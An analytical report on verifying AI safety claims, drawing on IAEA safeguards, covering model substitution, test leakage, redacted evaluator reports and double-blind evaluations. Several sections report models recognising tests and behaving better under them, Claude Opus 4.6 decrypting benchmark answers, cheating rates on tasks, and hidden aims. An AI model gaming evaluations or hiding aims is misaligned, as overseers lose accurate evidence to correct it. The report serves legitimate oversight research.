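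### Whether customers get the model that was tested

Comparing the fingerprints of two files shows whether they are identical, but someone outside the company sees only the model's replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied companies that secretly replace an advertised model with a cheaper one, including companies that do so only for some requests or try to evade benchmark tests. They found the replacement hard to detect from questions and answers alone.

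Honest companies also make detection harder, because they change a model's replies by adjusting its settings or adding hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual replies that would be very unlikely from the claimed model under any normal settings. An auditor presumably needs the claimed model to calculate how unlikely a reply is, so this approach suits models with public weights better than secret ones.

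Those two papers are about companies that want to save money. A safety evaluator worries instead that the developer may have supplied an unusually cautious version for the test, or may have changed the model or its filters a week later with no intention to deceive. A cheap precaution would be to adapt Tolk's blind buys. After release, the evaluator would open an ordinary customer account under another name and repeat a random part of the test. If the model now gives dangerous answers much more often, the system differs from the one tested, even if the evaluator can't tell how.

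Certificates signed by the chips, or a proof system such as FlashProve, could link each answer to particular weights without this investigation, even for models used only inside the company.

### Secrets that the verifier keeps

Some checks work only if the verifier keeps details, such as the timing of a visit, secret from the inspected party. The IAEA normally gives a week's notice of a routine inspection, which is long enough for a plant to borrow material from another. Plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent normally get 24 hours' notice.

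At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections. The operator frequently sends details of its receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, without knowing when inspectors will come. Inspectors may check any day's entry, so falsifying one is risky. The IAEA can also inspect two plants at the same time, so that operators can't show it the same material at both.

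An AI evaluator's most important secret is usually the test itself, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model on them. A public test can fail even if the developer doesn't do this. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Some answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and software forums, where a model could come across them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

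An evaluator's private questions don't stay private for long when the model runs on the developer's computers. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 questions and puts a random 250 to each new model. After four models, the developer has received about 68 per cent of the questions. It may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily check.

Honest developers also worry about hidden questions, because a test might be designed to extract secrets. Besides keeping the output short, Baker and colleagues suggest letting the test query the model but not read individual weights. The developer could instead see more of the test in advance, though this would make cheating easier.

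### Models that recognise a test

Even if the developer has never seen a question, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a can of plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is in the room. The effect is much like that of Tolk's hidden switch, except that it can develop during training without anyone installing it and without the developer's knowledge.

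There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models by training a simple classifier on their internal states. For every model, the classifier rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random prompt from ordinary use more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

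It is less certain how much this awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

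OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

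The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's extra line identified the test as a benchmark and described what it measured. A model can try to look good if it correctly guesses the purpose of a test, but it may continue despite a warning if it mistakes the test for one of task completion.

Other results are mixed on whether a model's written remarks about being tested affect its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often a model acted covertly, and another, on open models, in which it had at most a small effect on their answers. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and an evaluator who reads only its reasoning won't notice.

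Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they know they are being tested. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, this internal evidence linked the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

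A larger test doesn't solve the problem. If Fable 5.2 cheats 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a benchmark and 34 per cent when it doesn't, then 10,000 more recognisable tasks will only measure the 7 per cent more precisely. The IAEA's glossary calls this kind of error systematic, and says that repeating the measurement can't reduce it. Inspectors estimate such errors by measuring standards whose true value they know, but evaluators have no model whose true behaviour they know in advance.

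The nearest substitute is a record of what the model did in real use, which Hsu and Arnesen used to find their gap. An outside evaluator could make the same comparison with a random sample of the developer's logs. Another method is to adjust the model's internal states. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted those states so that it behaved as it did with real users. Their method needs access to the model's internals, and they knew its normal behaviour because they had trained it themselves.

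Without such access, an evaluator may be unable to reach a conclusion. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

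## Publishing a conclusion when the evidence stays secret

An evaluator that reaches a conclusion usually has to announce it to people who will never see most of the evidence. The IAEA has done this every year since the late 1970s. AI evaluators began much more recently, and what they may publish varies a good deal from contract to contract.

### Different reports for the state, the Board and the public

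The most detailed work stays inside the Secretariat, the IAEA's staff. For each state, a group of specialists evaluates all the information relevant to safeguards. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that this group also works out how the state could obtain material for a bomb and how long each route would take. Inspectors pay most attention to short routes and sensitive materials. Managers and a committee review the group's plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

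The inspected state receives the findings about itself. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA sends the state the results of inspections and a conclusion for each material balance area. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must tell the state within 60 days what it did there. If the IAEA was following up a question or inconsistency, it must report the outcome within 30 days of establishing it.

The IAEA's Board of Governors gets the Safeguards Implementation Report, which covers every state and describes the problems the agency met during the year. Member states may read this restricted report, but the public gets only a statement of a few pages taken from it, with some background. The Director General also writes separate reports on the most serious cases, such as Iran.

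### What the public wording depends on

The public statement has a standard sentence for each kind of state. The state's agreement determines what inspectors may look for, which limits how strong the sentence can be.

| Agreement | States, 30 June 2025 | Strongest conclusion available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | 138 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
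| Comprehensive only | 45 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary, with a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| For particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |

The IAEA gives the total of 191 states and the 138 in the first row. The figure of 45 is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total.

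The IAEA gives a state with both agreements its strongest conclusion only after it finishes evaluating whether the state has undeclared material, which can take years. For 2023, it reached that conclusion for 74 of the 136 states that had both agreements, and the narrower one about declared material for the other 62.

In June 2025, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about 13 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, partly because their old small quantities protocols excuse them from sending even an initial report on their nuclear material.

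A careful reader can therefore learn something about the evidence from the wording alone, but anyone who overlooks the word "declared" can easily be misled. In 2011 the IAEA judged that a building in Syria that Israel had bombed in 2007 was very likely a secret nuclear reactor. In the following years it still concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Both findings could be true because the second covered only the material Syria had reported.

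### Who can challenge the IAEA's conclusion

The inspected state can best dispute the details, but it also has the most to hide. Members of the Board can question the Secretariat in closed session, though they don't normally see the inspectors' raw measurements. When the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, it relied on a written report by Director General Rafael Grossi. A few members could compare the report with what they already knew from their own satellites and spies, while the others had to trust the IAEA or an ally.

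Governments can examine the IAEA's method more closely than its evidence. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing enough material for a bomb. It also explained its revised procedure to 25 Board members and asked for their comments.

Later events sometimes test a conclusion too. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The American government insisted that it had. American investigators searched the country after the invasion and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The IAEA's earlier record in Iraq was much worse, because it raised no alarm about the secret programme in its routine reports in the 1980s.

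### What AI evaluators may publish

METR opened its post on GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish anything based only on information already public.

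Even so, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it considered the exercise an excellent step forward. The understanding may well have held, but readers can't know what would have happened if METR had found something alarming.

METR had better terms for its November 2026 report on Anthropic. The company could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. (This right to redact was broader than the one in Anthropic's October announcement, which limits redactions to agreed categories.)

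In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialise in examining how models work and behave. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the evaluator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol | Refuse approval, including for conclusions that depend on non-public information | Describe the terms, and publish what depends only on public information |
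| METR's November report on Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that redactions were made, and whether they mattered |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Publish independently within the agreed scope |

The right to disclose a redaction matters because companies that can quietly block reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators assess 100 models and find serious problems in 20. If the companies block 15 of those 20 reports, the public sees 85 reports, 5 of which describe serious problems. A reader would conclude that about 6 per cent of models have serious problems, when the true figure is 20 per cent. If evaluators can say that a company removed something important, readers at least know that information is missing.

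An evaluator can avoid these terms by working without the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having "no company involvement". Nobody else then has to approve the text, but the evaluator has no internal documents to quote.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, on the internal models of four companies, came closest to the IAEA's system of separate reports. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The private and public reports resemble the IAEA's findings for each state and its public statement. There was no equivalent of the IAEA's restricted report to its Board, which governments can read and discuss.

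### METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best example so far of a serious finding whose evidence is mostly secret. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer matters to more than Anthropic's competitors because progress could become too fast for people to supervise if AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving their successors.

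According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 11-week study ended on 29 October, included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so apparently it was not unanimous.

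The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about 23 months of its earlier progress in a year. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, or 13 to 35 months.

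When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The first explanation would weaken the headline estimate considerably, but readers can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

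METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

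### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The company said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors progress faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together with the published findings, it leaves the public with roughly this:

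| Subject | What the public can read | What METR saw but could not describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of progress | Growth in benchmark scores, with several alternative calculations | Key intermediate measures |
| Better algorithms | That faster growth in computing was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Obstacles | That METR found no obvious bottleneck | Details of the bottlenecks |
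| The future | General reasons why the pace might rise or fall | Forecasts |

METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. According to its report, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, about which both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust how METR weighed the evidence, as well as its account of what it saw.

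Some things were missing for reasons other than redaction. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there was no passage to redact, and readers know about the check only because METR mentioned it.

Bot Mutiny also reports that METR disclosed a conflict of interest. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That pressure is hard to remove, because even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer to grant it access.

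### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

A reader with access to secret material can also notice when a company's public account sounds more reassuring than its private one. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two.

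METR, which had the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version of the Risk Report would have had little reason to suspect this.

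### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of METR's November report. The company had until 4 December to supply it or explain the cuts "redaction by redaction", according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

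Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to Byrne that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and did not discuss them individually. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess, and said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

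Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking instead for only a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because a rival can't learn anything from a document that a committee keeps secret. Anthropic could still reasonably worry that the committee would publish it. In November 2018 another Commons committee compelled a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and the following month it published about 250 pages of them.

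Commons committees can formally demand papers but have little power to enforce those demands, especially against a company based abroad. The British government's own specialists don't have guaranteed access either. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

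### When to believe a conclusion without its evidence

People accept conclusions from secret evidence fairly often, and sometimes they are right to. If an information barrier shows a green light to indicate more than 2 kg of plutonium, outsiders don't need to see the neutron counts, because physicists agree on how to convert counts into a mass. Readers have to trust that the equipment was genuine and the inspectors were honest, but they don't have to trust the inspectors' judgement.

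There is no such agreement about how to measure AI's effect on research, or the risk that people lose control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of this risk is too young for much talk of audits and verification. Companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. Cotra warns in the subtitle that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment".

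I think this is a stronger objection to secrecy than the suspicion that evaluators are dishonest.

 

Even honest, competent people can read an ambiguous file differently, and the usual way to find out who is right is to let others examine it. But publishing evidence about what speeds up AI research may help a rival speed up too, which would add to the risk METR was measuring.

A conclusion based on secret evidence is more credible when other evidence supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found a doubling easy to believe because it fitted statements from OpenAI and Anthropic and the progress anyone could observe. The companies' statements are weak support because they come from the parties under examination, but the public performance of new models is better evidence.

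Readers can also consider what the company would have liked the evaluator to find. METR's criticism of the August report is easy to believe because Anthropic had no obvious reason to want it published. Whether Anthropic would have wanted the doubling reported is less clear. A doubling in the speed of a company's research is alarming for safety but may please investors, so Anthropic's agreement with the finding is weak evidence for it.

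### A second reader

One remedy is to let another reviewer see everything and say whether the published account is fair. METR has done this for Anthropic's reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts to compare, and METR found the redactions justified on balance. METR said at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

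A second reader will also sometimes disagree with the developer. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey whose small sample and loosely framed questions provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Nobody has publicly done the same for METR's November report. Anthropic already uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Either could be given the full text, though neither specialises in measuring the pace of AI research.

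The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two reviewers' mistakes are. Suppose each reviewer misses a serious flaw 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 9 per cent of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses happen because the company left a crucial document out of the file it gave to both, they both miss the flaw about 18 per cent of the time, and a third reviewer who reads the same file cannot bring this below 15 per cent. The second reviewer should therefore be able to ask for documents that the first never saw.

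### Rules for what a company may remove

Published criteria for redactions would make it easier to tell necessary ones from convenient ones. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the redactions by four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them.

American freedom of information law has a stricter version of this. An agency that blacks out part of a document must normally mark how much it removed and which legal exemption it relied on. If the requester sues, the agency usually has to justify the deletions in a detailed list, and a judge can read the original in private. In the first letter, Byrne asked Anthropic for something close to that list. Labeling each gap with a category such as "training method" or "forecast" would reveal little, except in the few cases where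 the category is itself secret.

Redaction rules don't cover evidence that was never in the document. METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions to comment on. It also noted that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, but only summarised them. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A company facing strict redaction rules could respond by writing vaguer reports.

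Redactions could also expire. An estimate of algorithmic progress that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of little use two years later, when everyone has better methods. Publishing it then would be too late to affect decisions about the models concerned, but it would show whether METR had interpreted the evidence well, much as the search of Iraq did for the IAEA.

### A restricted body that receives everything

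The nine members of the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee may read classified material about the intelligence agencies. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports, but each report must state whether anything was removed. METR negotiated a contract that gives it much the same right to disclose whether anything was removed.

A similar committee for AI could read the unredacted report and tell the public whether METR's conclusions followed from it. It would see more than the IAEA's Board, which receives a detailed account but not the full evidence. Its members would need technical staff to do the actual review, because an estimate of algorithmic progress means little to most politicians.

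Each new reader adds some risk of a leak. If 20 members and staff each had a 1 per cent chance of disclosing the text, the chance of a leak would be about 18 per cent. A government might reasonably accept that risk for a report that contains measurements and forecasts but no model weights, particularly if readers had to use a secure room and could take no copies. Anthropic has less reason to accept it, because it would bear the loss from a leak while the public would get most of the benefit.

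## Which safety claims can be confirmed under these limits

Even a committee that had read every redacted page would have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and how hard that is depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can check in seconds whether two files hold the same weights by comparing their fingerprints, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is hiding a goal.

Developers increasingly put their claims into a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes inability cases, in which the developer argues that the model can't do serious harm, from control cases, in which the developer accepts that it could and relies on safeguards to prevent it. *A Structured Approach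 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds claims that hold only under stated constraints. An evaluator with limited access will find it more useful to sort claims by the evidence they need than by these categories.

| Claim and published example | Least evidence that would justify a conclusion | How to contain the information | What stays in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Which model is in use.** Services on the marketplace OpenRouter say they run Qwen3.8-27B. | A match between the tested and the served weights, and proof that the replies came from them | A cryptographic proof or an enclave | Filters, hidden instructions and tools around the model |
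| **A dangerous ability is below a threshold.** METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. | Tests of a version without safeguards, by people who try hard to bring out the ability | Remote access under a confidentiality agreement, or an enclave for fixed questions | Whether the model held back, and whether the test measures the danger |
| **Safeguards resist misuse.** Anthropic reported in 2025 that new filters cut the success of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. | Attacks by skilled people who can adapt, on the safeguards customers face | Remote access, with the weights left at the developer | Better attacks after the test |
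| **The company followed a procedure.** OpenAI listed the outside recommendations it adopted for gpt-oss. | Dated records, a repeat of some of the work, and interviews | Reading on the premises and random sampling | Missing records, and whether the procedure was any good |
| **The weights are well protected.** Anthropic announced stricter security for them in May 2025. | Inspection of the defences and serious attempts to get past them | Supervised visits, and a dummy file in place of the weights | Undiscovered flaws and disloyal staff |
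| **The model has no harmful aims.** Anthropic concluded in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. | No agreed minimum, but at least internal states, training history and records of real use | Evaluators on the premises, using tools on the developer's computers | Whether any current method would find a well-hidden aim |

### Files and records

Every other claim depends on the model's identity, because test results for one model provide little evidence about another. Baker and colleagues observe that most possible rules on AI pose much the same problem of identifying which models, data and code someone used, so that inspectors can run the required tests on them.

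Cai and colleagues describe an auditor who sees only the model's replies, assumes that the service is honest, and looks for evidence against this. The auditor can wrongly accuse an honest service or fail to detect that another model has been substituted. *API-TAIL* measured both kinds of error. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest services. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

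That is useful against a company that cheats thousands of customers, since many auditors can check it repeatedly, but it is weak support for a safety finding. Models with similar designs or training can behave very much alike, which is the underlying difficulty noted in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

Even confirming that a model's weights match exactly verifies only part of a product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion about the company despite assessing the examined part correctly. A developer can relax a filter or give the model a new tool without changing the weights. It may also run an internal version with wider permissions than the public one.

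Procedures are easier to confirm, often without access to the weights. For gpt-oss, outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing records of test runs and details of the retraining method. OpenAI then listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. Anyone can compare that list with the published method, though only the assessors saw the test runs. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a stronger finding, in which auditors reproduce a company's internal tests and confirm that it followed its own rule for releasing the model.

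### Abilities a model doesn't have

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) accepts behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a model has an ability, and of many narrow limits on its abilities. It does not accept them as sufficient evidence that a model cannot contribute to a catastrophe.

The wording of a finding should therefore show how hard the testers tried. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a modest conclusion, auditors with three weeks of API access found "no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The same paper says that such an audit can't detect abilities that only sophisticated methods would bring out, so the finding doesn't show that the system is incapable of this, though a hurried reader will take it that way.

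Whether a safety claim can be confirmed also depends on how far the model is from the threshold. METR (2026) could judge GPT-5.6 Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical level despite unreliable time-horizon estimates, because it had other reasons to think the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Rough measurements are enough when a model is far below the threshold, but they will not support any conclusion as models get closer to it.

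### Defences against theft

In May 2025, Anthropic announced a limit on how much data could leave the systems that hold its weights. An evaluator can check a rule like this without access to the weights. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, and the company says that nobody could send out more than 5 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm. The evaluator could place a dummy file of the same size on the same systems and hire someone to try to smuggle it out. If the limit works, sending out the whole file will take at least 200 days or set off the alarm.

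An evaluator's failed attempt at theft is limited evidence of security, because real thieves may have more time or an accomplice on the staff. The evaluator may also attack the wrong target. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that defend their public service well but leave the training systems behind it comparatively exposed. They also report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two leading developers.

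A successful attack is much firmer evidence, at least of a weakness. METR's *Updates* reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October 2026 they reported new vulnerabilities. Fixing these will somewhat strengthen OpenAI's claim that the system is secure, but nobody knows how many others the two missed.

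### Hidden aims

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Because this claim is about risk rather than the models' aims, a developer can support it partly by showing that a model is too weak to do much harm, or that monitors would catch it. Those arguments will weaken as models improve, and the case for low risk will then depend more on what a model is trying to do.

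Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't settle whether a model has a hidden aim, because a model that hides an aim during a test produces the same results as a model that never had it. The argument is sound for any test the model can recognise. It is less convincing when applied to a long record of real use, in which the model would have to keep the aim hidden from millions of people. But a model could be waiting for an opportunity that has not yet come up.

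Internal states may provide better evidence. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. Such a classifier would still be of limited use if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the classifier would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. The researchers also knew which answers were deceptive, but nobody has that information for an aim that a model developed by itself.

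METR recommends looking at the developer's incidents and at whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Reviewers therefore need the model's history as well as the finished model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says it included a formal model of this threat. A formal model makes assumptions easier to find and dispute, but it doesn't establish that they are true.

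### How far to trust the developer

All of these claims are harder to confirm if the developer may be lying. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that differ largely in how much deception the auditor could detect:

| Level | What the auditor does | Deception it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months | Any intentional concealment |
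| Moderate | Spends months checking records, repeating tests and questioning staff | Sophisticated fraud, and systems nobody mentioned |
| High | Monitors the whole company for years | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
| Very high | Verifies continuously, inspects at short notice and takes sample chips apart | Only entirely new tricks and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

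They guess that the first level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more, while the upper two could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered the upper two not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, but they acknowledge that the cheapest kind can show little.

### From a developer's claim to a published finding

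Suppose a developer declares that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to misuse its model succeed. This figure means little until the parties agree on what they are counting. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats a success rate as an estimate for a stated population of attacks and a stated definition of success. In this example, an attempt is one message, possibly disguised, that asks for help with a chemical weapon. It succeeds if the reply contains any step on a list that specialists drew up. The declaration also names the version of the model and its filters.

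The evaluator has a private collection of 10,000 such messages, and neither party wants to hand over its secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published in August, announced a pilot in which Google faced the same problem. Google used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the replies. Anthropic and the British institute had tried the method in 2024, but only with public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a dataset.

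A test of the 1 per cent claim could follow the same steps:

1. The evaluator draws 299 messages at random, and the parties agree that this will be the size of the test.
2. Both check the enclave's attestation. The developer sends in the weights and the filters, since a test of the bare model would say nothing about the product. The evaluator sends in the messages and a scoring program.
3. Each side may hide parts of its code from the other. In the design that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe, hidden code may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
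4. The enclave runs the test, releases the number of successes and shuts down.

| Item | Who holds it | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and filters | The developer, with an encrypted copy in the enclave during the test | Their fingerprints |
| Messages | The evaluator, with 299 of them in the enclave during the test | How the evaluator built the collection |
| Transcripts | The enclave until it shuts down, unless the parties let the evaluator keep them | Nothing |
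| Result | Both parties | The number of attempts and successes, the date, and any earlier runs |

Suppose all 299 attempts fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, each attempt would fail with probability 0.99, and all of them would fail with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. A higher rate would make this result less likely. The evaluator could therefore publish a statement like this: "None of 299 messages drawn at random from our collection succeeded against this version and its filters. The success rate for this collection is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence."

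Even a developer whose claim is correct may not pass this test. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, for example, the chance that all 299 attempts fail is only 22 per cent. A test of 473 attempts could allow one success and give the same confidence, as long as the parties choose that number beforehand and don't extend a test that has gone badly.

Repeated tests create the opposite problem. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that tried 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best. A developer with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-message test once. If it tests 27 variants with that same rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 75 per cent. The public therefore needs to know about earlier runs, preferably from a log that the developer can't edit.

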